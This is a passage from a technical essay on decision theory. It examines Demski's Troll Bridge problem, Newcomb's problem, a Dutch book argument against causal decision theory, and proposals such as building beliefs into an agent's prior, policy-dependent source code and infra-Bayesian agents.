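The reader thought that a causal decision theory is only as good as its method of generating counterfactuals, and that using counterfactuals "absent further specification" is not a solution. A weak X doesn't provide that specification. To plan a trip to market, an agent has to infer that crossing the bridge would put it on the far bank and that it could reach the market from there. If X is too weak for such inferences, the agent can't plan the trip, but if X is also strong enough for reasoning about its own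 proofs, the troll's argument may apply again. Demski has not said how much logic X can safely contain.

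## Newcomb's problem and the limits on free counterfactuals

Demski set out Permissive CDT in detail to show that it leaves agents too free. His test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In the version in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a small box contains $1. A big box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box, and nothing otherwise. After the predictor has decided what to put in the big box, the agent can take it alone ("one-box") or take both boxes ("two-box").

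Every agent that one-boxes gets $10 and every agent that two-boxes gets $1, so EDT one-boxes. CDT in the narrow sense two-boxes, because the choice can't change what is in the boxes and taking both always yields a dollar more than taking one. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, derives this argument from the general principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off.

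### Two hypotheses about the boxes

Permissive CDT allows either view. Let p be the agent's probability that it will one-box. Since the predictor is perfect, p is also the probability that the big box is full. Demski compares two sets of counterfactual beliefs:

- the *physical hypothesis*: C(U | one-box) = 10p and C(U | two-box) = 1 + 10p
- the *logical hypothesis*: C(U | one-box) = 10 and C(U | two-box) = 1

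| p | Physical: one-box | Physical: two-box | Logical: one-box | Logical: two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

An agent that is sure it will two-box is in the first row. It gets $1, as both hypotheses predict, so the result doesn't favour either. The hypotheses disagree about what this agent would get by one-boxing, but planning to one-box as an experiment wouldn't settle the question, because an agent that had firmly decided to one-box would be in the last row, where both hypotheses predict $10.

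The middle row looks more promising. Suppose the agent plays many rounds and the two actions look about equally good once it counts the value of experimenting, so it can't predict its own choice. The physical hypothesis predicts 5 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, but the agent gets 10 when it one-boxes and 1 when it two-boxes. The logical hypothesis is right about whichever action the agent takes, so experience ought to favour it.

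### A belief that experience doesn't correct

Demski argues that it doesn't. Suppose the agent's beliefs are the prices in a logical inductor, and traders who bet on the physical hypothesis have most of the money. A share in one-boxing, worth whatever the agent would get by one-boxing this round, costs $5. A similar share in two-boxing costs $6. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys one share in one-boxing and sells one share in two-boxing.

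The agent one-boxes and gets $10. The counterfactual payoff of an action the agent takes must equal its actual payoff, so the first share rises to $10 and the logical trader gains $5. This rule doesn't apply to the second share, because the agent didn't two-box. The physical traders now know that the big box was full, so they conclude that two-boxing would have yielded $11. They still dominate the market, so the second share rises from $6 to $11. The logical trader sold that share at $6 and is down $5 on it, which cancels the gain.

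If the agent two-boxes instead, the trader gains $5 on the second share. But the physical traders then conclude that the big box was empty, so the first share falls from $5 to $0, and the trader again breaks even. Buying more of one share than it sells of the other wouldn't help, because the trader would then only be betting on which action the agent takes and would earn nothing for being right about the payoffs.

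Later rounds don't correct the 11 either. If the agent two-boxes the next day and gets $1, then under the physical hypothesis this is because the big box was empty that day. The belief about the 11 concerns a past round, in which the agent can no longer two-box.

Supporters of two-boxing would see nothing to correct, because there really were $11 on the table. Demski objects that an agent in the five-and-ten problem should be able to learn what the $10 bill is worth by taking it, and he thinks physical beliefs interfere with this. Eisenstat once defended such beliefs with the example of an agent who suspects that the predictor fills the box only when the agent one-boxes as an experiment. An agent with physical beliefs one-boxes only as an experiment, so no result could refute this suspicion. Demski agrees that nobody could learn in that situation, but doubts that this justifies a learning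 rule that lets the physical hypothesis dominate forever in the ordinary problem.

Demski hasn't proved that the physical hypothesis would dominate forever. One reader pointed out that a share in the action not taken never pays out, so it is worth only what somebody will pay for it. The physical traders might have to sell their shares to logical traders, who value them much less. Demski answered that the price settles where purchases and sales balance, which favours whoever has more money. But he also said that he had only tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose.

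### Refunded bets

A *conditional bet* is cancelled and refunded if its condition isn't met. Suppose the logical trader makes the same two trades at the same prices, but as conditional bets:

| Agent's action | Trader's result with lasting shares | Trader's result with refunded bets |
|---|---|---|
| one-boxes | +5 − 5 = 0 | +5, other bet refunded |
| two-boxes | −5 + 5 = 0 | +5, other bet refunded |

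The trader now makes money whatever the agent does. As the trader gets richer, the prices move towards 10 and 1, and the agent learns to one-box. The agent learns slowly when its choice is predictable, because the trader's average gain per round is 20p(1 − p), which is $5 when p is one half but only about 20 cents when p is 1%.

Ordinary conditional probabilities correspond to bets of this kind, so an agent that uses them can learn to one-box. But proofs also constrain these probabilities, so an agent that relies on them won't cross the troll's bridge. Basic counterfactual statements avoid that problem because neither a proof nor the fact that an action wasn't taken has to settle them. This freedom lets an agent cross the bridge, but it also lets the agent keep believing in the 11.

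### A set of bets that guarantees a loss

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), Demski argued that a bookie could make one against any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. He found that version too loose and revised it in 2020. For an agent with physical beliefs and p = 0.5 in Newcomb's problem, the revised argument works as follows.

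1. The agent's counterfactual expectation for two-boxing is $6, and its conditional expectation is $1.
2. Before the agent chooses, the bookie offers it a certificate for 20 cents. If the agent two-boxes, the certificate pays $6 minus whatever the agent gets from the boxes. If it one-boxes, the certificate pays nothing.
3. The agent isn't choosing between the boxes yet, so it uses its ordinary probabilities. If it two-boxes, it will get $1 from the boxes and the certificate will pay $5. The chance of this is one half, so the certificate is worth $2.50, and the agent buys it.
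4. As the agent chooses, the bookie offers to buy the certificate back for 10 cents. The agent can combine either action with selling or keeping it.
5. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it were to two-box, it would expect $6 from the boxes, so the certificate would pay nothing on average. If it were to one-box, the certificate would be void. Either way, selling looks better.
6. The agent sells. It has lost 10 cents, whichever action it takes.

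In general, the certificate for an action a is worth

P(a) × |C(U | a) − E(U | a)|

in advance, and the bookie can exploit the agent whenever this is positive. (If the counterfactual expectation is the lower of the two, the bookie reverses the sign of the payment.) In Newcomb's problem, the certificate for either action is worth 10p(1 − p). If the two expectations agree, the certificate has no value in advance and the agent won't pay for it.

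Demski concludes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, whatever method produces them. He doesn't conclude that agents should follow EDT. Eisenstat had favoured something like Permissive CDT for some time, but this argument eventually persuaded him. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a similar argument against narrow CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). They first describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extend it to a Dutch book over time.

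### Assumptions and objections

To set the terms, the bookie needs only the two expectations and the probability of the action, all of which the agent also has, and he makes money without predicting the choice. The argument assumes that buying the certificate doesn't change the probability of each action or anything else that matters. One reader objected that a bet on your own action gives you a reason to take or avoid it. Demski suggested multiplying all the payments by 0.001 to make them too small to affect the choice, but admitted that this wasn't completely convincing.

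Some people hold that ordinary probabilities shouldn't apply to your own actions. In reply, Demski cites an argument about an imp that sits on your shoulder and predicts what you will do without influencing you. The imp should have ordinary probabilities about your actions, which suggests that you should too. A reader objected that the imp never has to choose, so it never faces the bookie's second offer. Demski agreed and said he used the imp only to support an intuition.

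Another possible defence is that by the time the agent sells, it has learned which action it is taking. Demski replies that the agent has made no new observation and is only considering each action in turn. Even if it had learned something, an agent that will want to sell the certificate no matter what it learns shouldn't have bought it.

If the agent knows from the start that it will two-box, however, then p = 0 and both certificates are worthless. The agent can believe forever that one-boxing would yield nothing, and no bookie can make money from this belief. Demski concedes this, but replies that realistic agents are rarely certain of their own choices, and that CDT is supposed to give good advice to every agent, including uncertain ones. His complaint about actions with probability zero is weaker. An agent that held a bet on one-boxing might rate "one-box and pay to cancel the bet" above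 "one-box", but it would do neither, so the bookie would earn nothing. *Dutch-Booking CDT* already noted that the possible loss shrinks with the probability of the action, so a disagreement about a rare action costs little.

The source of the agent's uncertainty also matters. One commenter considered an agent that is uncertain only because it explores at random. It buys a certificate for an action it would take only if exploration forced it to. When it makes its usual choice, it sells the certificate, which is void in that case. The certificate has value only in the forced cases, when the agent may still hold it, so a loss isn't guaranteed. Demski responds by separating the agent's program from the theory that advises it. He agrees that this agent isn't certain to lose money, but thinks CDT still gives it bad advice about the rare action.

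The bets also seem to depend on the agent being short-sighted. If it foresaw the second offer and knew that it would accept, it could refuse the first and keep its 10 cents. But it would then pass up a certificate it values at $2.50 because it couldn't trust itself to hold on to the certificate. A CDT agent has a similar conflict with its later self in Newcomb's problem, where it would want to commit to one-boxing before the prediction. According to Demski, an EDT agent avoids such conflicts whenever the payoff depends only on the actions it really takes, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. An action then affects only the branch of the future in which the agent takes it, so the agent's earlier and later selves rank the options for that branch the same way.

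Foresight doesn't always prevent the loss. Schwarz describes a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which an agent first decides whether to press a button and is then offered a bet, which Ahmed assumes it should accept. If the agent presses, it is certain to lose $0.50 overall. If it doesn't, it gains $0.50 if the predictor expected this and loses $1.50 otherwise. Let q be the agent's probability that the predictor expected it not to press. The expected value of not pressing is then 2q − 1.5 dollars, which is less than −0.5 when q is below one half. In that case, a CDT agent presses, knowing that it will lose $0.50.

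A defender of CDT can reply that this loss was the lesser evil, as Schwarz does for a different case in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. In that case, each agent has a partner who follows the same theory, so followers of CDT lose $5 each, while followers of EDT gain $5 on average. Given her partner, a CDT agent who acted differently would face an expected loss of $15. Schwarz concludes that her vulnerability doesn't reveal any inconsistency in what she values.

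This reply works less well for Demski's bets. The agent could have refused both offers, taken the same boxes and ended up 10 cents richer, whatever the boxes contained. Two-boxing rests on the principle that you shouldn't choose something you know to be worse than an available alternative, and Ahmed argues that this principle should apply to sequences of choices as well as single ones. An agent that buys the certificate and sells it back breaks the extended principle. A CDT agent with foresight can avoid this by refusing to buy, so the argument is strongest against an agent that considers each bet without anticipating the next.

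### Agreement in fact, freedom in hypothesis

It seems that an agent can't both cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book. Crossing requires counterfactual expectations that don't have to follow proofs, but avoiding the Dutch book requires them to equal the agent's conditional expectations, which do follow proofs. Demski proposes a compromise: counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in every situation that actually occurs but may differ in situations that the agent only reasons about.

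The agent from the previous section is an example of how this could work. Its counterfactual expectations are 9.8 for crossing and 0 for staying. As before, L is the statement that crossing leads to an explosion.

| Situation | E(U \| cross) | C(U \| cross) | Value of the bookie's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| what happens: L has no proof | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 |
| what the argument supposes: L has a proof | −10 | 9.8 | 19.8 × P(cross) |

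The Löbian argument starts by supposing that the second row is true. Under that supposition, the agent's expectations differ, so a bookie could exploit the agent. But the agent still crosses there, which blocks the argument, so the situation in the second row never arises (as long as PA proves only truths). In the first row, the expectations agree, so a bookie can't exploit the agent. The agent crosses only because it would be exploitable in a situation that doesn't occur.

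Demski's view of exploitation fits this. Under the definition in *Logical Induction*, a trader exploits the market even if its profits are unlimited only in an imagined world where particular undecidable statements are true. Demski says in the comments on his post that he is convinced only that an agent should avoid actually losing unlimited money.

The compromise removes much of the freedom that Permissive CDT gave the agent. If an agent is uncertain of its choice and faces a perfect predictor, its counterfactual expectations must be 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so it one-boxes. But matching conditional expectations doesn't always favour one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is fairly good but knows no more than the agent does about what the agent will choose. The choice then gives the agent no further evidence about the big box, so its conditional and counterfactual expectations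 both favour taking the extra dollar. Demski regrets that a theory that still treats the prediction as depending on the agent's algorithm, as some logical graphs would, must either two-box here or be open to the Dutch book.

### What a restricted theory would need

Demski wants a theory in which the two expectations agree for a reason and not by coincidence, and he calls it *restrictive counterfactual decision theory*. Its rules would have to make the expectations converge over time wherever the agent gets good feedback, without forcing them to be equal at all times. A proof of "if B, then A" also must not be enough to establish C(A | B).

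One of his two suggestions is to add axioms to Permissive CDT that would let the agent learn the logical hypothesis in Newcomb's problem without stopping it from crossing the bridge. He doesn't say what these axioms would be.

The other is to base decisions on a new kind of conditional bet. A bookie normally builds a bet on A given B out of two simpler ones, a bet on "A and B" and a hedge that returns the stake if B is false. If the agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the proof refutes "the agent crosses and gets 10", and a bet on that statement immediately becomes worthless. The price of a bet on getting 10 given a crossing therefore falls to zero, even if the agent never crosses.

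Demski's "conditional contract" would tie the two simpler bets together so that nobody could trade them separately. A trader who found the proof and bet on an explosion would get a refund whenever the agent stayed, and would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded. If the agent kept crossing safely, this trader would keep losing, and the price could stay near 10 despite the proof. In Newcomb's problem, the refunds would still let the logical trader make money.

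An agent with such contracts would probably need the chicken rule again, because a bet conditional on an action with probability zero is always refunded, so its price isn't useful. Demski doesn't expect this to bring back the original problem, since the agent may also cross because the contracts favour crossing. The philosophical drawback is more serious. Philosophers have questioned the formula P(B & A) / P(B) for cases in which B has probability zero, but as far as Demski knows, they still accept it wherever it is defined. His contracts would depart from it even in those cases, and he says that the idea "sounds like a huge hack".

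He also hopes that experience will help correct an agent's expectations. If its counterfactual and conditional expectations for an action keep differing, it would be valuable to find out which is right, so a patient agent that doesn't fear a catastrophe should try the action. He conjectures that the two expectations then converge. In Newcomb's problem, this would require something like refunded bets, because trying one action doesn't correct a lasting belief about the other.

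*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes the problem as mostly settled apart from the mathematics, but its summary says "I have not yet concretely constructed any way out." One commenter claimed to have a fairly simple theory that passes Troll Bridge, avoids the Dutch book and cooperates with copies of itself, but hadn't fully formalised it. The commenter later added that whether the theory one-boxes depends on the setup of Newcomb's problem.

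Another reader, who had proposed the troll that targets a separate system X, thought more than formal work was missing. An agent that can never revise its belief that it would get 10 from crossing might do well on the bridge, but the reader didn't consider such a fixed belief a reasonable account of counterfactual thinking. The reader wanted a method that makes crossing depend only on what the agent otherwise believes about the consistency of PA. The method would also have to correct counterfactual expectations that don't match conditional ones, a correction Demski leaves to experience.

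## Putting the relevant facts into the prior

If crossing should depend only on what the agent believes about the consistency of PA, a designer could build the right belief into the agent without changing how it compares actions. This would avoid counterfactual methods.

The methods described so far make this shortcut attractive. The logical graph, the revised proof-length test and Demski's crossing agent each gave crossing a sensible value only after somebody had supplied a fact that the agent's own reasoning didn't. An agent's prior can already contain facts that the agent doesn't have to work out. If the supplied fact is enough by itself to give crossing a sensible value, the agent can hold it as an ordinary belief, without a new kind of conditional or a rule for drawing arrows.

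Demski comes close to this view in the discussion of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He says he could put a lot of his prior probability on crossing being worth 10 and staying being worth 0. Experience would only confirm this belief, and being born with it doesn't seem to him like a delusion. He still wants the agent to use counterfactuals, though, so that the troll argument can't undermine the belief. The reader he was answering objected that the agent succeeds only because its designer ignores the confusing parts of the problem and inserts the useful conclusion "directly into its prior". The reader doubted that anyone would call this a solution.

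Untidiness wouldn't matter much if the shortcut worked, which depends on how the agent holds the belief. Another reader of the same post thought axioms were a poor choice, because an agent can use its beliefs about the world as axioms only if they are consistent, and no human's beliefs are. Demski answered that the axioms could record which probabilities the agent has. The probabilities could then conflict as long as the axioms describing them were consistent. For example, a proof-based agent could search for proofs about what a logical inductor's market expects, though he admits this would be convoluted.

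A fact can therefore enter the prior as an axiom or as a probability. We can see how each affects the bridge problem by rerunning the earlier derivations with one belief added.

### "PA is consistent" as an axiom

Suppose the proof-based agent reasons in a larger theory, T, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The troll still blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and PA proves a contradiction. T rules out such a contradiction, so T proves "if the agent crosses, then U = +10". Line 1 of the program then makes the agent cross, and the agent gets 10 if PA is in fact consistent.

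The old derivation now fails at its last step. Suppose T proves that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses anyway. It still follows that T is inconsistent. But the troll checks only whether PA is consistent, and T's inconsistency could come from the new axiom rather than from PA. The derivation therefore can't show that the bridge explodes, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

Demski complained that the original agent was sure of an explosion when it should have been unsure, but the new agent is sure of a safe crossing. Suppose an explosion has a utility of −1,000,000 instead of −10. For someone with a one-in-a-thousand doubt about PA, crossing then has an expected utility of about −990, so they should stay. The agent with the axiom has no such doubt, so it crosses.

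The axiom also stops helping if the troll watches T. This is arguably the natural version of the problem, because the troll is supposed to punish unsound logic in the agent, and the agent now reasons in T. Every step of the original derivation still holds with T in place of PA, so the agent becomes certain of an explosion if it crosses, and it stays.

A designer could add the consistency of T as an axiom. The resulting agent crosses safely if the troll watches T, but stays if the troll watches the new theory. An agent also stays if the troll watches a theory stronger than its own, because any contradiction in the weaker theory is also a contradiction in the stronger one. Adding infinitely many such axioms doesn't end the regress, because the result is still a single theory that a troll can watch.

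The diagonal lemma lets us write a single axiom that asserts the consistency of the whole theory, including the axiom itself. But the theory would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including "if the agent crosses, then U = +10". So the agent crosses, and a troll who watches this theory for inconsistency blows up the bridge. Without the axiom, the agent would have stayed and got 0.

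One reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argued that the agent's prior should strongly favour the consistency of PA until somebody finds a contradiction. If PA is inconsistent, mathematics collapses and the agent should stay. If PA is consistent, then in the reader's view the agent can't prove that crossing is bad on the assumption that it has crossed, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

Demski replied that the consistency of PA doesn't stop anyone from making strange suppositions and seeing what follows. To prove that A implies not-not-A, for example, one supposes A, then not-A, and derives a contradiction. A rule against suppositions that conflict with earlier ones would forbid even this proof. He suggested that the reader was really struggling with Löb's theorem, which lets one take an absurd conclusion out of the supposition that produced it. The reader thanked him but still felt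 the proof was wrong.

Demski's reply is correct about the logic, but it doesn't settle whether the reader's prior would help an agent that can take risks. The reader asked only that the prior give most of its probability to the relevant facts, not that it treat them as an axiom.

### "I never give crossing probability zero"

When the agent weighs probabilities, the troll acts only if the agent crosses by line 1, the chicken rule, after assigning probability zero to crossing. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom doesn't help, because the troll responds to the agent's actual probabilities. If these respect the enlarged theory, the troll's response in effect depends on that theory.

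A more direct remedy would be to add the belief N, "I never give crossing probability zero". If N is true, the troll never acts. N is also true of the original agent, provided that PA is consistent and the agent gives probability zero only to what PA refutes. So N looks ideal for the prior.

Suppose the designer adds N as an axiom. Let T now be PA plus N, let the agent's probabilities respect T, and let L again be "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". We reason in T:

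1. Suppose that T proves L and that the agent crosses.
2. By N, the agent didn't cross by line 1, so it crossed by line 3.
3. But if T proves L, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can't have crossed by line 3.
4. This is a contradiction. So if T proves L, the agent doesn't cross.
5. If the agent doesn't cross, L is true because its first half is false. So if T proves L, L is true, and by Löb's theorem T proves L.
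6. By step 4, T then proves that the agent doesn't cross.
7. The agent's probabilities respect T, so it gives crossing probability zero. T can prove this too, which contradicts N.

So T is inconsistent. A shorter argument gives the same result without the troll. N concerns only one probability, but it implies that T doesn't refute crossing. An inconsistent theory refutes everything, so N also implies that T is consistent. Since N is an axiom of T, T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is therefore inconsistent. An agent that knows its probabilities respect its logic can't safely adopt such an axiom about any action.

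N was true before the designer inserted it, but inserting it made it false, because N is about the probabilities of whichever agent holds it. What the agent then does depends on what "respecting logic" means. Demski explains in the discussion of *Troll Bridge* that giving probability zero to whatever the logic refutes is equivalent to giving probability one to whatever it proves only if the logic is consistent. If the logic is inconsistent, an agent following the first rule gives everything probability zero, then crosses by line 1, and the bridge explodes. An agent following the second rule gives everything probability one, including both crossing and staying, and has no usable expectations.

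Leaving N out of the axioms and giving it probability one instead doesn't help. The agent's logic is then PA again, and the original derivation shows that PA proves L. An explosion happens only when N is false, so L implies that the agent crosses only if N is false. If the agent assigns probability zero to N being false, it must also assign probability zero to crossing. Line 1 then makes it cross, and it gets −10.

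A less confident agent avoids this disaster, but it doesn't cross either. Take the earlier agent that gives a misfire 1% and crossing 50%, so that N has a probability of 99%. The proof of L eliminates the 49% chance of a sensible crossing. If the agent then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, its beliefs change as follows:

| | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
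| Probability of N | 99% | 98% |
| Probability of crossing | 50% | 2% |
| Probability of N if the agent crosses | 98% | 0% |
| Conditional expectation for crossing | 9.6 | −10 |

The belief hardly changes, but the agent loses it in the one case where it would have been useful. After the proof, the probability of crossing always equals one minus the probability of N. So the more confident the agent is that it never gives crossing probability zero, the closer to zero the probability it gives crossing.

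The same table applies if the agent instead gives most of the probability to PA's consistency. For an agent that gives probability zero to exactly the sentences PA refutes, N is true if and only if PA is consistent.

If the agent kept the probability of N at 98% while it considered crossing, it would expect about 9.6 and cross. But it would then be using a counterfactual method, because it would be holding fixed a belief that supposing it crosses would otherwise change. So although the prior contains the right fact, the agent still needs a rule against revising it when it considers crossing.

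### Treating the action as evidence about one's program

Another kind of prior is over which program the agent is running. Jessica Taylor, in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), argues for abandoning worlds in which a fixed program returns something it doesn't return. Nobody has given a good account of these worlds, and she thinks that in a sense nobody could, because they are incoherent and reasoning about them far enough leads to a contradiction. The problems that motivated them remain, so she offers two replacements.

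Under *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what the agent would have got by acting otherwise. Its options are the actions it is uncertain about while it believes that it controls its choice. It can work out what necessarily follows from taking each action, then choose the one with the best guaranteed result. The proof-based agent already does this, so the same difficulties arise. In her discussion with Demski, Taylor agreed that nonrealism probably needs something like the chicken rule and that Troll Bridge is a problem for approaches that use that rule.

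Her other replacement is *policy-dependent source code*. Suppose the agent runs program A, which takes the $5. When the agent considers taking the $10, it supposes that it is running a different program, B. This is false but not impossible. A proof that A takes the $5 then doesn't show what taking the $10 would yield, so spurious proofs no longer mislead the agent, and Taylor concludes that it doesn't need the chicken rule. The supposition also implies a different past. If the agent is running B, its programmers wrote B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor expects these differences to trace back to different random events, different starting conditions or even different laws of physics.

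At the bridge, everything depends on which program the agent supposes it is running if it crosses. Let w be the probability, given a crossing, that the program crosses because it expects a good result, and suppose that the troll punishes any other reason. Crossing is then worth

10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10,

which is better than staying if w is above one half. An agent with w = 0.99 expects 9.8 and crosses. An agent with w = 0.01 expects −9.8 and stays. Both have coherent beliefs, and the difference lies in their priors about programs.

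One commenter, drawing on Pearl's method, proposed that the agent suppose it runs a copy of A modified only to return the other action in the present situation. Taylor accepted this as a way to change the program as little as possible. But she had told Demski that inserting special cases is a "stupid" way to evaluate the alternatives, which a troll could punish. The modified program crosses because of a hard-coded exception, not because crossing looks good, so under this rule w is 0 and the agent stays. Taylor agreed with another commenter that the alternative program is underdetermined. She thought this often makes no difference, or that one can assume a suitable family of programs, but that it remains a theoretical problem.

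Demski asked why varying the program was better than keeping it fixed and imagining that it ran differently. He suspected that the proposal only moves the contradictions to the relation between the program and the people who wrote it. Taylor answered that the proposal leaves no logical contradiction in the imagined world, so the agent can reason about that world without limit.

His more serious question was what else changes. Suppose an agent has faced a choice between left and right many times, and left always gives a reward of 10 and right a reward of 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a version of itself that has seen the same history and still goes right. Such a program might be likely only in a very different world, perhaps one where this choice is so rare that going right gives 100. The agent would then go right for a reward that doesn't exist in its own world.

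Demski made this more precise with "exception-selves". The exception-self with number N goes right if it has played at least N rounds and has gone right in at most one round in N. Suppose the worlds that produce such programs vary widely, and one in ten offers a much higher reward than the real world. By about N = 10, an exception-self will probably exist in one of these high-reward worlds. Whenever the agent has gone right in less than 10% of rounds, going right looks like evidence that it is this program, so it goes right again. It would average 9.5 per round instead of 10 and would never learn to stop. Demski admitted that he was not being rigorous about how the agent might reason.

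Taylor replied that all the alternatives are strange. If an agent built to earn as much as possible goes right, then either going right earns the most, the agent is pursuing something else, or it isn't pursuing any goal consistently. She considered the first possibility the hardest to imagine, and it is the one that a fixed program requires. She also compared the case to the smoking lesion and expected her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still thought it would fail on the problem he had sketched.

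Taylor wanted the agent to choose its policy without first taking its observations into account, while still using everything it can prove. Demski considered an agent that also ignores its proofs. He saw no reason to expect such an agent to have good beliefs about how each program behaves, since connecting a program to its behaviour takes "actual reasoning, not simply a good enough prior". But he thought that once the agent does that reasoning, the old questions about spurious proofs and Troll Bridge come back.

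### A payoff as an axiom and as an expectation

The most direct fact to insert is Demski's own example, that crossing yields 10. Adding it as an axiom amounts to another claim of consistency. Let T be PA plus "if the agent crosses, then U = +10", and let the proof-based agent reason in T. By line 1, the agent crosses, and T can prove that it does, so T proves that U = +10. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge, making U = −10, if the agent crosses and T is inconsistent. T then proves its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent, and the bridge explodes.

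If PA and the axiom that PA is consistent together prove only truths, the proof-based agent fares as follows:

| Axiom added to PA | Troll watches PA | Troll watches the agent's whole theory |
|---|---|---|
| none | stays, gets 0 | stays, gets 0 |
| PA is consistent | crosses, gets 10 | stays, gets 0 |
| crossing yields 10 | crosses, gets 10 | crosses, gets −10 |
| the agent's whole theory is consistent | crosses, gets 10 | crosses, gets −10 |

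The agent in the last row gets 10 by luck. Its theory is inconsistent no matter what the troll watches, and the agent would cross even if it could see that the bridge was on fire.

The belief about the payoff works better as an expectation that proofs don't control. The reinforcement learner keeps crossing if its initial estimate of the payoff is high. In Diffractor's market, the traders who start with the most wealth determine whether the agent crosses. Neither agent has a theory that the inserted fact could make inconsistent.

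The reader who objected to Demski's prior replied that one could equally build an agent that always believes crossing yields −10, and that this agent would be right because the bridge would explode if it crossed. That is correct if the troll counts crossing against one's own expectations as a bad reason. If the troll reacts only to an inconsistency in PA, the agent is wrong but never crosses to find out. In either case, the agent cannot tell from the inside which prior is better.

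The reader also argued that learning can't supply it. If nobody can point to a wrong inference in the troll argument, a method that learns to make good inferences would learn to make the argument's inferences too, and would refuse to cross. If somebody can point to the mistake, a designer can remove it directly, and the agent doesn't need to learn.

Demski thought the mistake was, as before, the step from proving an if-then statement to treating it as a counterfactual. He also complained that the reader was being inconsistent, having first worried that an agent might learn its way into the problem and now objecting to a method that rules the problem out. The reader answered that such a method would be welcome and would make the learning approach unnecessary. Demski's diagnosis is plausible, but knowing which inference to avoid doesn't get the agent the 10.

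### Infra-Bayesian agents

An ordinary Bayesian agent learns reliably if one of its hypotheses describes the world correctly and completely. An *infra-Bayesian* agent can also use partial hypotheses, which are sets of probability distributions that share some constraint, such as "crossing yields at least 9 on average", and leave everything else open. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result within the set. The hoped-for guarantee, as Demski summarises it in the discussion of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, is that if the world satisfies one of the agent's partial hypotheses, the agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can.

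This looks like a good way to insert a fact about the bridge. The designer needs to include only the constraint on the payoff and doesn't have to describe the troll or the agent's program. But Demski wrote that a meaningful solution to Troll Bridge has to respect logic, and that infra-Bayesian agents don't. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, asked him for a simple scenario where this would make such an agent fail.

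Demski had none, and said he wasn't claiming that the agent would fail. He probably didn't even want to call ignoring logic a defect, he said. He found it unclear how to set up an interesting Troll Bridge for an agent without logic, since he didn't count a troll that punishes exploration as interesting. He thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents and other reinforcement learners would handle the bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that did badly there.

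He still wanted to know *how* they would do it. A very capable learner presumably reasons logically internally, even if its learning algorithm doesn't mention logic, and the algorithm's success wouldn't explain how that reasoning avoids the troll argument. Kosoy suggested studying the bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of provability logic, but didn't know what would come of it.

They also disagreed about why an agent should respect logic. Demski's usual argument is that an agent that doesn't will lose money to traders who do. Kosoy asked why this matters if nobody in the agent's environment can make those trades, since she values good beliefs only as a means to good results. Demski accepted this as a weakness, but thought the argument had led to too many attractive principles for him to abandon it. If Kosoy is right, an agent at the bridge has no duty, apart from getting good results,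 to let a proof lower its expectation, and it can keep the belief in a safe crossing that its designer gave it.

Kosoy's agents can use logic without being bound by it. In a variant she calls Turing reinforcement learning, the agent is uncertain about both the world and the results of computations, and it learns about them together. Demski suggested that such an agent could hold a partial hypothesis under which some computation's output is correct. It might then have one hypothesis under which a theorem prover is right that crossing is disastrous, and another under which crossing yields at least 9. If the second is true, the guarantee requires the agent to do at least that well in the long run, so it can't keep acting on the theorem prover's output.

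But the guarantee requires that the agent be able to try a hypothesis without ruining its future. Kosoy gives an example that meets this condition, in which time is divided into separate episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next. The agent has finitely many hypotheses and chooses among them at random, favouring those that have led to high rewards. At the bridge, a troll could count that random choice as a bad reason for crossing. Every trial crossing would then end in an explosion, so the hypothesis that crossing yields at least 9 would be false for this agent. The guarantee would still hold, but it would imply nothing about crossing.

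The reader who disputed Demski's prior distrusted all guarantees of this kind, because one can prove any subjective method optimal by the standard of its own prior. Demski thought this objection applied only to weak guarantees. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, is guaranteed never to do much worse than any computable predictor, which is a substantial guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent built on it, is guaranteed only to take the action that is best according to its own prior, which Demski considered hardly a guarantee at all. He considered the infra-Bayesian guarantee closer to the useful kind, since it concerns rewards the agent actually gets. But it covers only constraints that are among the agent's hypotheses, so it doesn't cover the safe crossing if the designer leaves that out.

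### Which facts an agent can start with

A proof-based agent can safely start with an axiom saying that a theory is consistent, provided the theory is consistent and doesn't include that axiom. This gets the agent past any troll who watches that theory or a weaker one, but no consistent axiom of this kind gets it past a troll who watches everything it believes. If an agent's conditional expectations follow proofs, assigning 99% probability to its own good behaviour doesn't help, and assigning 100% is disastrous.

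The designer can safely put a payoff of 10 for crossing into the prior if the agent treats it as an expectation that proofs don't lower, and if the troll punishes only inconsistency or a misfire of the chicken rule. The designer has to know in advance that both conditions hold, because an agent with the same prior will cross and get −10 if the troll punishes any crossing that PA proves to be bad.
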